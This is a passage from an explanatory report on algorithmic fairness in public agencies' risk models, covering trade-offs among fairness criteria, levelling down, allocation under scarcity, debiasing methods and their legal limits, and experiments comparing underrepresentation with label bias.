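The theorems also don't rule out coming close on several criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but not how near is near enough in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined this in *The Possibility of Fairness*, using data on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. They looked for lists of people with roughly equal false positive rates, recall and precision across groups, even though 30% of the people on each list were wrong choices. Such a list existed at some length in 29 of 32 combinations of outcome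 and group. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes 20.

This result is only somewhat encouraging. Many of the 32 combinations had base-rate gaps of under 5 points. More importantly, the computer picked its lists from people whose outcomes were already known, whereas an agency has to choose people before it knows their outcomes. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model to produce such a list is a separate problem.

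Improving a model on one criterion does not always make it worse on another. If better inputs raised precision from 60% to 80% in Groups C and D and recall stayed at 60%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 3.75%. The gap would shrink from about 17 percentage points to about 6, and fewer blameless people in both groups would be wrongly flagged. The theorems concern the trade-offs that remain after an agency has made such improvements, so they are a poor reason to keep a bad model.

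The base rates here are calculated from recorded outcomes. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, but these figures measure new arrests. Chouldechova points out that American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, policing creates part of the gap in base rates. The whole gap between Groups A and B in the previous section came from uneven checking, so the fairness criteria would not conflict there if the labels were accurate.

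An agency can't necessarily remove the conflict by evening out its records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work on hiring data in which researchers resampled the cases until recorded base rates were equal. The usual measures then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies.

### Four positions on what to equalize

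Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that an agency should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and then apply one threshold to everybody. The city did this at first with Groups C and D. Everyone it flagged had a 60% chance of an error, and the average chance among those it didn't flag was 27% in Group C and 10% in Group D. False positive rates differed only because more people in Group C had a 60% risk. To close the gap, the city had to treat people with the same risk differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such adjustments can harm members of every group. Accuracy may even require using group membership. Women typically reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men.

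Their paper also contains the main objections to relying on calibration. A bank that wanted to refuse minority applicants could score everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but reliable borrowers in high-risk areas still get no loan. A public agency with poor inputs might do the same by accident. Biased labels are another problem. The health-cost model, for example, was calibrated for spending but not for health. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes less prone to such bias, such as arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones. That advice is sound, but some agencies have no better label.

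People who favour equal error rates argue that an innocent person's risk of a wrongful investigation should not depend on how many other members of her group made mistakes. This matters most when the state does something severe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of detention, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, and argues that due process requires equal false positive rates. It suggests that equal recall may matter more for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold.

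But when the agency decides, it has only a score and does not know who is blameless. Equalizing error rates means treating people with the same score differently depending on their group, which Green notes American antidiscrimination law would generally bar. Equal error rates also depend on labels, as calibration does, so if officials overlook errors in one group, the measured false positive rates are wrong too. An agency can also equalize error rates by harming the better-treated group, as happened with the lottery in Group D.

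Equal flag rates are practical because the city can check them without knowing the true outcomes. If it has good reason to think that a recorded difference comes from uneven checking, as with Groups A and B, equal flag rates may be closer to the truth than anything it could learn from its labels. The criterion also suits decisions about who gets an opportunity. Chouldechova considers it appropriate for jobs and university admissions, where the law may require proportional selection. American employment law uses a looser version, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

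Equalizing flag rates makes flags less accurate when the difference in base rates is real. If the city flagged 300 people in each of Groups C and D, its total workload would stay at 600, but it would drop 100 applicants in Group C who had a 60% risk and add 100 in Group D who had a 10% risk. Correct flags would fall from 360 to 310, and wrong flags would rise from 240 to 290. If flags brought help, the city would reach 45% of the people in need in Group C and 65% in Group D, even though Group C has twice as many of them. An agency could also equalize flag rates while choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

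Green objects to treating the choice among these criteria as the whole problem. In his view, computer scientists consider a single decision in isolation and then find they cannot make it fair. He proposes reducing both the inequalities that lead to different base rates and the harm that follows when a decision goes against someone. Chouldechova's arithmetic supports reducing the harm. If the city cut the delay after a flag from 30 days to 3, the difference in average waiting time between blameless people in Groups C and D would fall from 5 days to half a day, with the model and the criterion unchanged. Simpler forms might also prevent many errors in Group C.

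This is probably the best option where an agency has the power to take it. The team that builds the model often controls neither the benefit rules nor the consequences of a flag, and changing them may take years, during which applications keep arriving. Some harms are also hard to reduce. If a city has 100 homes and 2,000 people who need one, 1,900 people will still go without, even if the refusal letter is gentler.

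### When several communities compete for the same places

When the number of places is fixed, giving one to a community leaves fewer for the others. The conflict among fairness criteria then extends to the benefits people receive, and *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) demonstrates further impossibility results for this case. Two rules may both aim to make help equally effective for every group but be incompatible because they measure each group's benefit against different benchmarks.

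Most agencies also have more than two groups to consider, and the groups overlap. Suppose a city screens 400 blameless applicants, 100 in each combination of sex and ethnicity, and wrongly flags 20 majority men, 10 majority women, 10 minority men and 20 minority women. The false positive rate is 15% for men, for women, for the majority and for the minority, so checking sex and ethnicity separately would show no disparity. But minority women are wrongly flagged twice as often as minority men.

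Checking every combination usually leaves fewer ways to satisfy several criteria at once because, as Bell and colleagues showed, base-rate gaps among overlapping groups are at least as large as those among the broader groups they come from. The groups also become small. If a group has 20 blameless applicants and a true false positive rate of 10%, chance alone will produce no wrong flags in about 12% of audits and a rate of 20% or more in about 13%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often give false alarms because of noise in small groups, while rigid thresholds miss significant gaps in larger ones. He proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and shows how small a gap the data could reveal.

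#### Equality by making one group worse off

The random flags in Group D are an example of levelling down, the term Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* for reaching equality by worsening results for the better-served group without helping the other. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designers can first move some Black patients with uncertain predictions from "low risk" to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the designers can still close any remaining gap in recall by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more cancers undiagnosed among white patients without helping any Black patient.

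Debiasing software commonly searches for the most accurate model among those with a small enough gap between groups. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the model's confidence in it is low, and both groups have such predictions. The software therefore loses the least accuracy by raising one group a little and lowering the other a little, which can happen without anyone intending it.

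Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits on public data about income and credit. In both, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's results got worse. They do not claim that the losses were avoidable, because the usual reports give only the size of the gap and not each group's results. They also cite a study of image-recognition models in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

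Their alternative is a minimum standard, such as a recall of at least 70% in each group. A model that falls short in one group must improve there, but the standard doesn't require it to get worse elsewhere. This seems clearly better for cancer screening, provided the clinic can scan the additional patients. It is harder to apply when the number of places is fixed. If a crisis team can see 100 people a month, seeing more people from one community means seeing fewer from another. Whether that is justified depends on who needs the place more. If an agency publishes each group's results as well as the gap between them, people can see whether one group's improvement came with a loss for another.

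#### Prioritization under scarcity

The rule for allocating places can create disparities even if every prediction is correct. Moon and Guha (2026) compared two such rules mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Under a hierarchical rule, the agency ranks categories of people by need or risk and serves them in order until places run out. Everyone in the last category it reaches has an equal chance of getting a place. Under a weighted rule, each category receives a fixed share of the places. Moon and Guha then calculated the chances of communities that are spread unevenly across the categories, assuming no discrimination within any category.

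An invented example illustrates their result. Two communities have 1,000 members each. The top category contains 100 people from the first community and 10 from the second, and everyone else is in the category below. With 1,000 places, the hierarchical rule serves about 52% of the first community and 48% of the second. With 110 places, it serves 10% and 1%. The difference grows from about 5 percentage points to 9, but the ratio rises from 1.1 to 10. Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the difference, while a person waiting for help is more likely to experience the ratio. The 5-point tolerance of Bell and colleagues also ignores the ratio, so it would accept false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

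Moon and Guha applied the rules to shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024. Families ranked above single adults, and refugee claimants were more often in families. If only 5% of the shelter population could get permanent housing, the hierarchical rule would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people. The difference is about one percentage point, but it gives refugees a 26% higher chance of being housed. A weighted rule that reserved 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults cut this relative advantage to 13%.

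The weights in that example were arbitrary, and the model covers a single round of allocation, whereas real agencies often combine several rules. Once there are too few places even for the top category, further scarcity does not change the ratio, which then depends on how the communities are spread across the categories.

A weighted rule also has a drawback that the ratio doesn't show. In the invented case, splitting the 110 places equally between the two categories would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 2.3. But 55 of the 110 people in the top category would go without help, 50 of them from the first community.

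## How the main debiasing methods work and what they assume

Once an agency has chosen a fairness criterion, it can try to make its model meet that criterion in three ways. It can change the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing), or how it uses the finished scores (post-processing).

A set of 1,000 closed files from the invented city contains 800 from a new Group E and 200 from a Group F. Investigators recorded an error in 160 of Group E's files (20%) and 80 of Group F's (40%). The right debiasing method depends heavily on whether that difference is real.

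### Changing the training data

The simplest method is to delete group membership from the inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, 2016) call this ineffective because other inputs can act as proxies for group membership. Kamiran and Calders (*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, 2011) trained models on four public datasets with and without the group column. Removing the column hardly changed the gap between groups in favourable predictions on three datasets and cut it by about half on the fourth. The city could also delete proxies such as district, but each deletion may remove information about real errors. Deletion is enough only if no proxies remain or the labels are accurate.

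Oversampling gives a small group more influence by copying its files. With three extra copies of every Group F file, both groups would have 800 files and equal influence in training. But the copies add no new people, and a flexible model may memorize quirks of the people whose files are repeated. As with Group B, copying also leaves the recorded error rate unchanged, here at 40%.

Copying records separately within each label until the groups match does change that rate. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests debiasing on crime data from Bristol, describes this method. In the city's files, it would turn Group F's 80 errors into 160 and its 120 clean files into 640, lowering the group's recorded error rate to 20%. An analyst could describe either method as oversampling Group F, but only this one changes how risky the group looks.

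MixUp creates artificial files by blending pairs of real ones. If x stands for a person's inputs and y for the label, the new file is

x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y_new = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Bo and colleagues drew both people from the same group. Suppose λ is 0.7, the first applicant has €2,000 in savings and an error (label 1), and the second has €6,000 and no error (label 0). The artificial applicant then has €3,200 and a label of 0.7. This adds variety that copying lacks, but it assumes that people between two real cases would have outcomes in between. That is doubtful when one of them belongs to a savings club and the other does not.

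#### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves every file as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders set the weight of a file as

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of files that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. In the city's files, 80% come from Group E, 20% from Group F, and 24% contain a recorded error.

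| Group | Label | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E | Error | 160 | (0.8 × 0.24) / 0.16 = 1.20 | 192 |
| E | No error | 640 | (0.8 × 0.76) / 0.64 = 0.95 | 608 |
| F | Error | 80 | (0.2 × 0.24) / 0.08 = 0.60 | 48 |
| F | No error | 120 | (0.2 × 0.76) / 0.12 = 1.27 | 152 |

The weighted error rate is now 24% in both groups (192 out of 800 in Group E and 48 out of 200 in Group F), so knowing an applicant's group gives no information about the label. Reweighting addresses the difference in recorded outcomes, but it leaves the groups at their original sizes, so Group F has no more influence on the formula than before. Copying whole files addresses the difference in size.

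The name "ReWeight" can also mislead, because Bo and colleagues use it for weights that depend only on group size. These weights would be 0.625 for Group E and 2.5 for Group F before rescaling, and they would leave the recorded error rates at 20% and 40%.

Kamiran and Calders also proposed a blunter method, "massaging", which changes the labels themselves. On these files it would change 32 of Group F's errors to "no error" and 32 of Group E's clean files to "error", starting with the cases where a preliminary model's predictions are least certain. The result is 192 and 48 errors, the same as the weighted counts above. Reweighting removes the same difference from what the model learns, though it looks gentler because every finding stays on file.

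In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) worked out how reweighting changes scores in logistic regression, a common type of formula, when group membership is an input. It moves each group's scores towards the overall error rate. In the city, it would multiply the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none) by about 0.47 for everyone in Group F and by 1.26 for everyone in Group E. A Group F applicant with a score of 0.70 would drop to about 0.53, below the city's threshold of 0.6. A Group E applicant would rise from 0.55 to 0.61 and be flagged. The smaller group's scores move further because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

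This shift is a correction if Group F's 40% comes from closer checking, but if the 40% is real, the model now underestimates Group F's risk. Ionescu and colleagues simulated the second case with accurate labels. When a minority had the higher base rate, reweighting led to about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members, while overall accuracy barely changed.

### Changing the training

Instead of altering the files, the city can alter what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the model h with the fewest errors. Constrained training adds a limit, for example

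minimise error(h), subject to |FPR_E(h) − FPR_F(h)| ≤ ε

where FPR is the false positive rate and ε is the largest gap the city will accept. The penalty form puts a price on the gap instead:

minimise error(h) + λ × |FPR_E(h) − FPR_F(h)|

This λ sets how much extra error the city will accept to narrow the gap by one percentage point. It is unrelated to the λ in MixUp.

Suppose training has found two candidate models, one with an error of 12% and a gap of 10 percentage points, and the other with an error of 13% and a gap of 3 points. The method chooses the model with the lower total of error plus λ times the gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 13 and 13.3, so it chooses the first model. With λ at 0.2, they are 14 and 13.6, so it chooses the second. A firm limit of 5 points on the gap would rule out the first model.

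Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, connected the two forms. Their algorithm trains an ordinary model, increases the penalty for any limit the model breaks, and retrains with new weights on each mistake. It repeats this until further changes would gain little, then returns a random mixture of the models it has trained. If both gaps in the example run in the same direction, the city could randomly assign two in seven applicants to the first model and the rest to the second. The gap would then be exactly 5 points and the error about 12.7%, lower than with the second model alone. But whether an applicant is flagged may depend on which model was randomly chosen, which the city could find hard to defend.

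The algorithm can handle limits on flag rates, false positive rates and recall. It can't handle calibration or equal precision, because those criteria concern the people a model flags, and that group changes with each candidate model. If the city's limits contradict one another, the guarantees of Agarwal and colleagues provide no assurance.

Constrained training requires data on each person's group in the training files, but not the group of a new applicant. If group is not an input, the model can treat Groups E and F differently only through proxies. For example, it might lower the scores of everyone in a district where many members of Group F live, including those in Group E. The limit on the gap is applied to the training files, so next year's applicants must resemble the people in those files for the gap to stay small.

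### Changing the outputs

The third option leaves the model unchanged and sets a different threshold for each group. Suppose the city has checked 1,000 applications at random and found the same counts as before, so the base rates of 20% and 40% are real. The city can then see how each threshold would have worked.

| Group | Threshold | Wrong flags | False positive rate | Correct flags | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
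| E | 0.5 | 64 of 640 | 10% | 136 of 160 | 85% |
| E | 0.6 | 32 of 640 | 5% | 96 of 160 | 60% |
| F | 0.6 | 18 of 120 | 15% | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| F | 0.7 | 12 of 120 | 10% | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| F | 0.8 | 6 of 120 | 5% | 32 of 80 | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.6 for everyone, a blameless applicant in Group F is three times as likely to be flagged as one in Group E. Raising Group F's threshold to 0.8 makes the risk of being wrongly flagged 5% in both groups. This flags 12 fewer blameless people but misses 28 more errors. The city could instead use 0.5 for Group E and 0.7 for Group F, which makes the risk 10% in both. Total flags would then rise from 206 to 260, so the choice may depend on how many investigators the city has.

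Either choice makes recall lower for Group F than for Group E, which disadvantages Group F if a flag brings help. Before the change, the model found 75% of the cases in Group F and 60% in Group E. Afterwards, it finds 40% in Group F and 60% in Group E under one choice, or 60% in Group F and 85% in Group E under the other.

Hardt and colleagues showed that fixed thresholds can equalize recall, but that equalized odds may require making some decisions at random. The city would always flag people above an upper threshold, never flag those below a lower one, and flag those in between with a set probability. Even then, no group's results can be better than those of the group the model predicts worst. In the table, a false positive rate of 5% comes with 60% recall in Group E but only 40% in Group F, so the city would have to make its decisions in Group E less accurate. Hardt and colleagues see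 this as an incentive to collect better information about the poorly predicted group, but the incentive works only if the agency can get that information.

Other adjustments change fewer decisions. "Reject option", which McConvey and colleagues tested on college records, changes only predictions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group, so it does little for a group with few borderline cases. Another method sets each group's threshold so that the same share of each group is flagged, which requires no outcome data.

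### What access each method needs

An agency can use any of these methods on a model it builds, but often not on one it buys. McConvey and colleagues explain that vendors' contracts generally forbid customers to inspect or retrain the model, so the agency has only the model's scores and its own data to work with.

| Method | What the agency must control | Must it know each new applicant's group? |
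|---|---|---|
| Removing protected inputs | Training data and retraining | No |
| Oversampling, MixUp | Training data and retraining | No |
| Reweighting | Training data and a training program that accepts weights | No |
| Constraint or penalty | The training procedure | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Scores only, plus past outcomes if the aim is equal error rates | Yes |

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on debiasing methods, notes that reweighting works with any type of model that can use the weights. For training programs that can't, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others in proportions that match the weights. The method of Agarwal and colleagues also treats the training program as a black box, but the agency must be able to run it repeatedly with different penalties for errors.

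All the methods except deletion require knowing which group each person in the training or test data belongs to. In *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) point out that British and European data protection law requires organisations to justify collecting this information. Some organisations don't collect it because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they aren't allowed to use it to test their systems.

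### When the assumptions fail

Most of the methods rely on the labels. Reweighting assumes that the recorded difference between groups is false, but that the labels still identify the right people within each group. The health-cost model shows how this second assumption can fail. Reweighting it would have given more places to Black patients, but to those with the highest costs, who were not necessarily the sickest. Thresholds and constraints that equalize error rates also depend on accurate labels. If investigators overlook many errors in Group F, the city will raise that group's threshold too far.

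Selective labels prevent the city from equalizing false positive rates unless it runs a random check like the one used for the threshold table.

Debiasing can also skew the next round of training data. With thresholds of 0.6 for Group E and 0.8 for Group F, the city would investigate 128 people in Group E and find errors in 75% of them. It would investigate 38 people in Group F and find errors in 84%, compared with 77% under a common threshold. A model trained only on those investigations would rate Group F as riskier than Group E by a wider margin than under a common threshold, even though the separate thresholds were meant to protect Group F.

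Every method that learns from past cases also assumes that future cases will resemble them. Bo and colleagues found that 58% of the features in their Bristol data had shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. They link some of these shifts to new rules on free school meals and to the COVID-19 lockdowns. A weight or threshold set before such a shift may no longer balance the groups.

Finally, someone has to choose the groups, and overlapping groups such as minority women are easy to miss or too small to adjust reliably. In McConvey and colleagues' college records, 154 of 168,550 students were in the category "Unknown Gender", which combined non-binary students, students who had declined to answer and students whose data were missing. A threshold for that category would treat people who may have nothing in common as one group. Some software also has to classify one group as disadvantaged.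 Two of the implementations that McConvey and colleagues tested did this by group size and ended up favouring groups that were already better off.

### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

With thresholds of 0.6 for Group E and 0.8 for Group F, the city investigates a Group E applicant who scores 0.7 but not a Group F applicant with the same score. If E and F are ethnic groups, ethnicity alone explains the difference in treatment.

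In American law, disparate treatment (direct discrimination in European and British law) is unequal treatment because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) concludes that a protected characteristic should have no direct effect on a decision if an agency wants to avoid disparate treatment claims. Group-specific thresholds give the characteristic a direct effect, so an agency that uses them to reduce disparate impact may commit disparate treatment.

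Waller and colleagues say that Britain's Equality Act makes it unlawful to change an outcome because of a protected characteristic, except in special cases. In its 2020 review of algorithmic bias, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government adviser, warned that some debiasing techniques risk introducing positive discrimination, which the Act forbids. It asked the government to issue guidance on which techniques are lawful. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) adds that imposing parity where groups truly differ could harm the protected group and would then most likely be unlawful.

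There is an exception for positive action. The UK government's guidance for employers, *Positive action in the workplace*, says organisations may take proportionate steps to reduce disadvantage or meet different needs. A welfare office might argue that a higher threshold for Group F is such a step. This argument would be stronger if the office could show that past checks had singled out the group, and weaker if the base rates really did differ.

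Accuracy is not a reliable defence for treating groups differently. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers had more accidents. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) says that an algorithm that deliberately favours a disadvantaged group is likely to be illegal in the United States after recent decisions against affirmative action in university admissions. It says similar systems could be easier to justify under EU law.

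The answer also depends on how a court understands the purpose of the law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) contrasts two views. Under anti-classification, any different treatment based on a protected characteristic is discrimination. Under anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires officials to consider group membership. The paper also criticises computer scientists for equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable, a simpler test than the one the law applies.

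Reweighting and constrained training are probably legally safer, because the finished model can apply one rule to everyone without knowing their group. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods this way partly to avoid "reverse discrimination" for which an organisation might be liable. But the city would still have chosen that rule for its effect on particular groups, so some legal risk remains. An agency with a purchased model usually lacks this option, because most of the adjustments it can make to the scores treat applicants differently by group.

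## Experiments that vary the training data

When a model makes more errors on one group, a common explanation is that the training data included too few people from that group. If that were usually the main cause, collecting more data from the group would be the remedy. Researchers can test this by altering a training set, retraining the same kind of model, and comparing its errors on an unchanged test set.

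### Missing people and wrong labels

Marina Ceccon and four colleagues ran experiments of this kind on seven public datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Five of the datasets are tables: Adult (income in the 1994 US census), Compas (reoffending), Crime (violent crime rates of American communities), Folktables (employment) and German (credit risk). The other two contain medical images: NIH's chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k's photographs of skin conditions. In each dataset, the researchers treated one group as disadvantaged and distorted only that group's part of the training data.

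- For underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the group.
- For label bias, they took people in the group with a positive label, such as "repaid the loan", and changed 20%, 80% or all of those labels to negative.
- For proxies, they measured how well a second model could guess group membership from the other inputs. They then deleted the strongest proxy, and the next strongest, until the guesses were no better than chance.

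The researchers trained three common types of model on the tables and neural networks on the images, repeating each setting ten times. No model used group membership as an input or included a fairness correction. The researchers measured the gaps between groups in recall, the rate of positive predictions (statistical parity), and balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the model gets right.

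The table gives the recall gap in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and the neural networks on the images. A positive is a desirable outcome or, in the medical images, a condition that needs attention. Proxy strength is an AUC, the chance that the second model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

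| Dataset and comparison | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
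| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tone | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing 80% of a group from the training data never moved the gap by more than 3 points, while changing 20% of the group's positive labels widened it by up to 13 points. They conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises underrepresentation, and that label bias combined with strong proxies is much more dangerous.

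The clearest exception is women in the Adult data. Leaving out 80% of them made almost no difference, but leaving out all of them cut their recall from 53% to 41%, while men's hardly changed. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the census data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, and a model trained only on men learns almost nothing about wives. Including even a few cases from a group in the training data may therefore be much better than including none.

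#### Why the labels mattered more

If the invented city discards four-fifths of a group's files at random, the remaining files still show the same relationship between the inputs and the outcome, whereas wrong labels change that relationship. The smaller sample makes the model's estimates noisier, but this matters little for a simple model with thousands of files.

Suppose a model makes a positive prediction for anyone whose chance of a positive outcome is at least 0.5. If someone changes 20% of a group's positive labels to negative, a member with a true chance of 0.6 appears to have a chance of 0.48 and loses the positive prediction. At 80%, even a member certain to have a positive outcome appears to have a chance of only 0.2.

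This calculation assumes that the model can recognise the group through proxies. If it can't, and the group makes up 40% of the people with a given set of inputs, changing 80% of the group's labels lowers the apparent chance from 0.6 to about 0.41 for everyone with those inputs. People in both groups then lose the positive prediction, so the gap may hardly change.

Something similar happened in Compas, where the proxies were weak. When all the positive labels were changed, recall fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the groups shrank by 2 points, so an audit of the gap alone would have shown a slight improvement. Deleting proxies can likewise narrow a gap by spreading the damage across both groups.

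#### How far the comparison goes

Removing 20% of a group and changing 20% of its positive labels are not equivalent on any common scale. The changed labels also belong to the kind of people on whom recall is measured, so a large effect on recall is unsurprising. The experiment shows that modest, systematic label errors can do more damage than large random gaps in coverage, but we can't infer from it how often agencies have either problem.

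Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving a group out of training may sometimes be better than including it with some incorrect labels, but the support for this claim is weaker. In six of the eight comparisons where they had changed 20% of a group's positive labels, the recall gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only for marital status, where it was 13 points. About 7 of those points appeared even when the labels were correct.

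The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise keeping scarce, well-labelled cases from a disadvantaged group mainly for testing, where they can reveal a problem that more training data might not fix.

### The data bias profile

An agency usually has no clean copy of its records to compare with the distorted ones. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a "data bias profile", a summary that an analyst can calculate from the dataset alone. It has three measures:

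- representation difference, which is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share;
- proxy strength, measured by the same AUC as in the table;
- separation difference, which is meant to detect label bias.

To calculate the separation difference, the analyst trains a model and checks how reliably it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. If a stands for the advantaged group and d for the disadvantaged group, then

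separation difference = ½ × [(AUC_a − AUC_d) + (AUC_a,d − AUC_d,a)]

AUC_a and AUC_d are the chances that a positive outranks a negative within the advantaged group and within the disadvantaged group, respectively. AUC_a,d is the chance that a positive from the advantaged group outranks a negative from the disadvantaged group, and AUC_d,a is the chance that a positive from the disadvantaged group outranks a negative from the advantaged group. Random errors in the disadvantaged group's labels make its positives harder to identify, which raises the result.

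When the researchers injected each bias, the matching measure generally rose and the other two stayed roughly level, although the separation difference barely changed in Compas. They also used the profile to predict whether deleting the strongest proxy would help. Deleting it narrowed the gap considerably for marital status in Adult, where proxies were strong, and hardly at all in Folktables.

The separation difference is a weak test for the kind of label bias that agencies' data may have. A real difference in base rates can raise it, because positives from the group with the higher rate will more easily outrank negatives from the other group. It can also miss a bias that follows a regular pattern, like the one in the health-cost model's label. A high value is a reason to check the labels against outside evidence, but the labels may be biased even when the value is low. The researchers acknowledge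 that it may not be possible to distinguish biased data from real group differences using numbers alone, and they set no cutoff for an acceptable profile.

### Changing each group's share

Earlier work had found that a group's share of the training data often has little effect on average error until that share becomes very small. In 2021, Rolf and colleagues, who proposed the scaling law for group errors, kept the size of each training set fixed and varied its mix of two groups. Their five datasets covered everyday images, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and the Adult income data. For skin lesions, average error rose sharply only when patients aged 55 or over made up less than about 20% of the training data. For everyday images, it rose steeply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80%. Between these extremes, average error changed fairly little, though the error for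 each group could change considerably.

Reweighting the smaller group helped most when that group had almost no cases, but it helped less than a better mix of data did. Reweighting had little effect on the course and income data and made the book-review model worse.

The same researchers used a pilot sample to plan a larger collection. They drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and estimated which mix would give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. On average, the recommended mix beat both equal shares and population shares. But when they planned a collection eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilots. An agency that planned a large collection from one small pilot could easily get the mix wrong.

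Later studies of images show that the effect of changing the mix of training data can differ between groups within one task. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise malignant lesions. When 95% of the training patients were men, the models did better for men. A balanced mix largely removed this gap in the ordinary model. But that model did best on the youngest group even when only 5% of the training patients were 50 or younger and 35% were over 80. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to see in older skin. They ran no formal significance tests, and the patterns changed on images from other sources.

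Demographically balanced training data can help with other visual tasks. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), fake-video detectors trained on balanced data were generally more accurate, and had smaller gaps between groups, than detectors trained on the same number of videos in an unbalanced mix.

#### Two plots for deciding whether to collect more

Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, turned this kind of experiment into a diagnostic method. Their representation association plot shows a model's AUC for each group as that group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%. The total number of people and the base rate stay fixed, so neither can explain a change in AUC. A sloping line means that the group's share affects the model's performance for that group. When two lines are flat but far apart, changing the mix would not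 close the gap between the groups.

The representation expansion plot shows results as the amount of data from each group grows. It covers every combination of group shares, such as 20% of the available men with 50% of the available women, so an analyst can see whether more data from one group helps the other, harms it or makes no difference.

The researchers applied both plots to Lifelines, a health study of 167,729 people in the northern Netherlands. Their models used first-round data to predict who would later develop type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease. The researchers compared men with women, people with and without a degree-level education, and people below and above 50.

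| Predicted disease | Groups compared | Result when the mix changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Age | Each group did worse when it had too small a share |
| Cardiovascular disease | Sex, education | Gaps remained about the same |
| Diabetes | Age, education | Gaps remained about the same |
| Diabetes | Sex | No clear gap at any mix |

For cardiovascular disease, predictions for people over 50 improved as their share of the training data rose to about half, then levelled off. Predictions for younger people did not worsen until the older group's share exceeded about 60%. A mix with 50–60% older people therefore worked well for both groups. For diabetes, adding data from either age group improved predictions.

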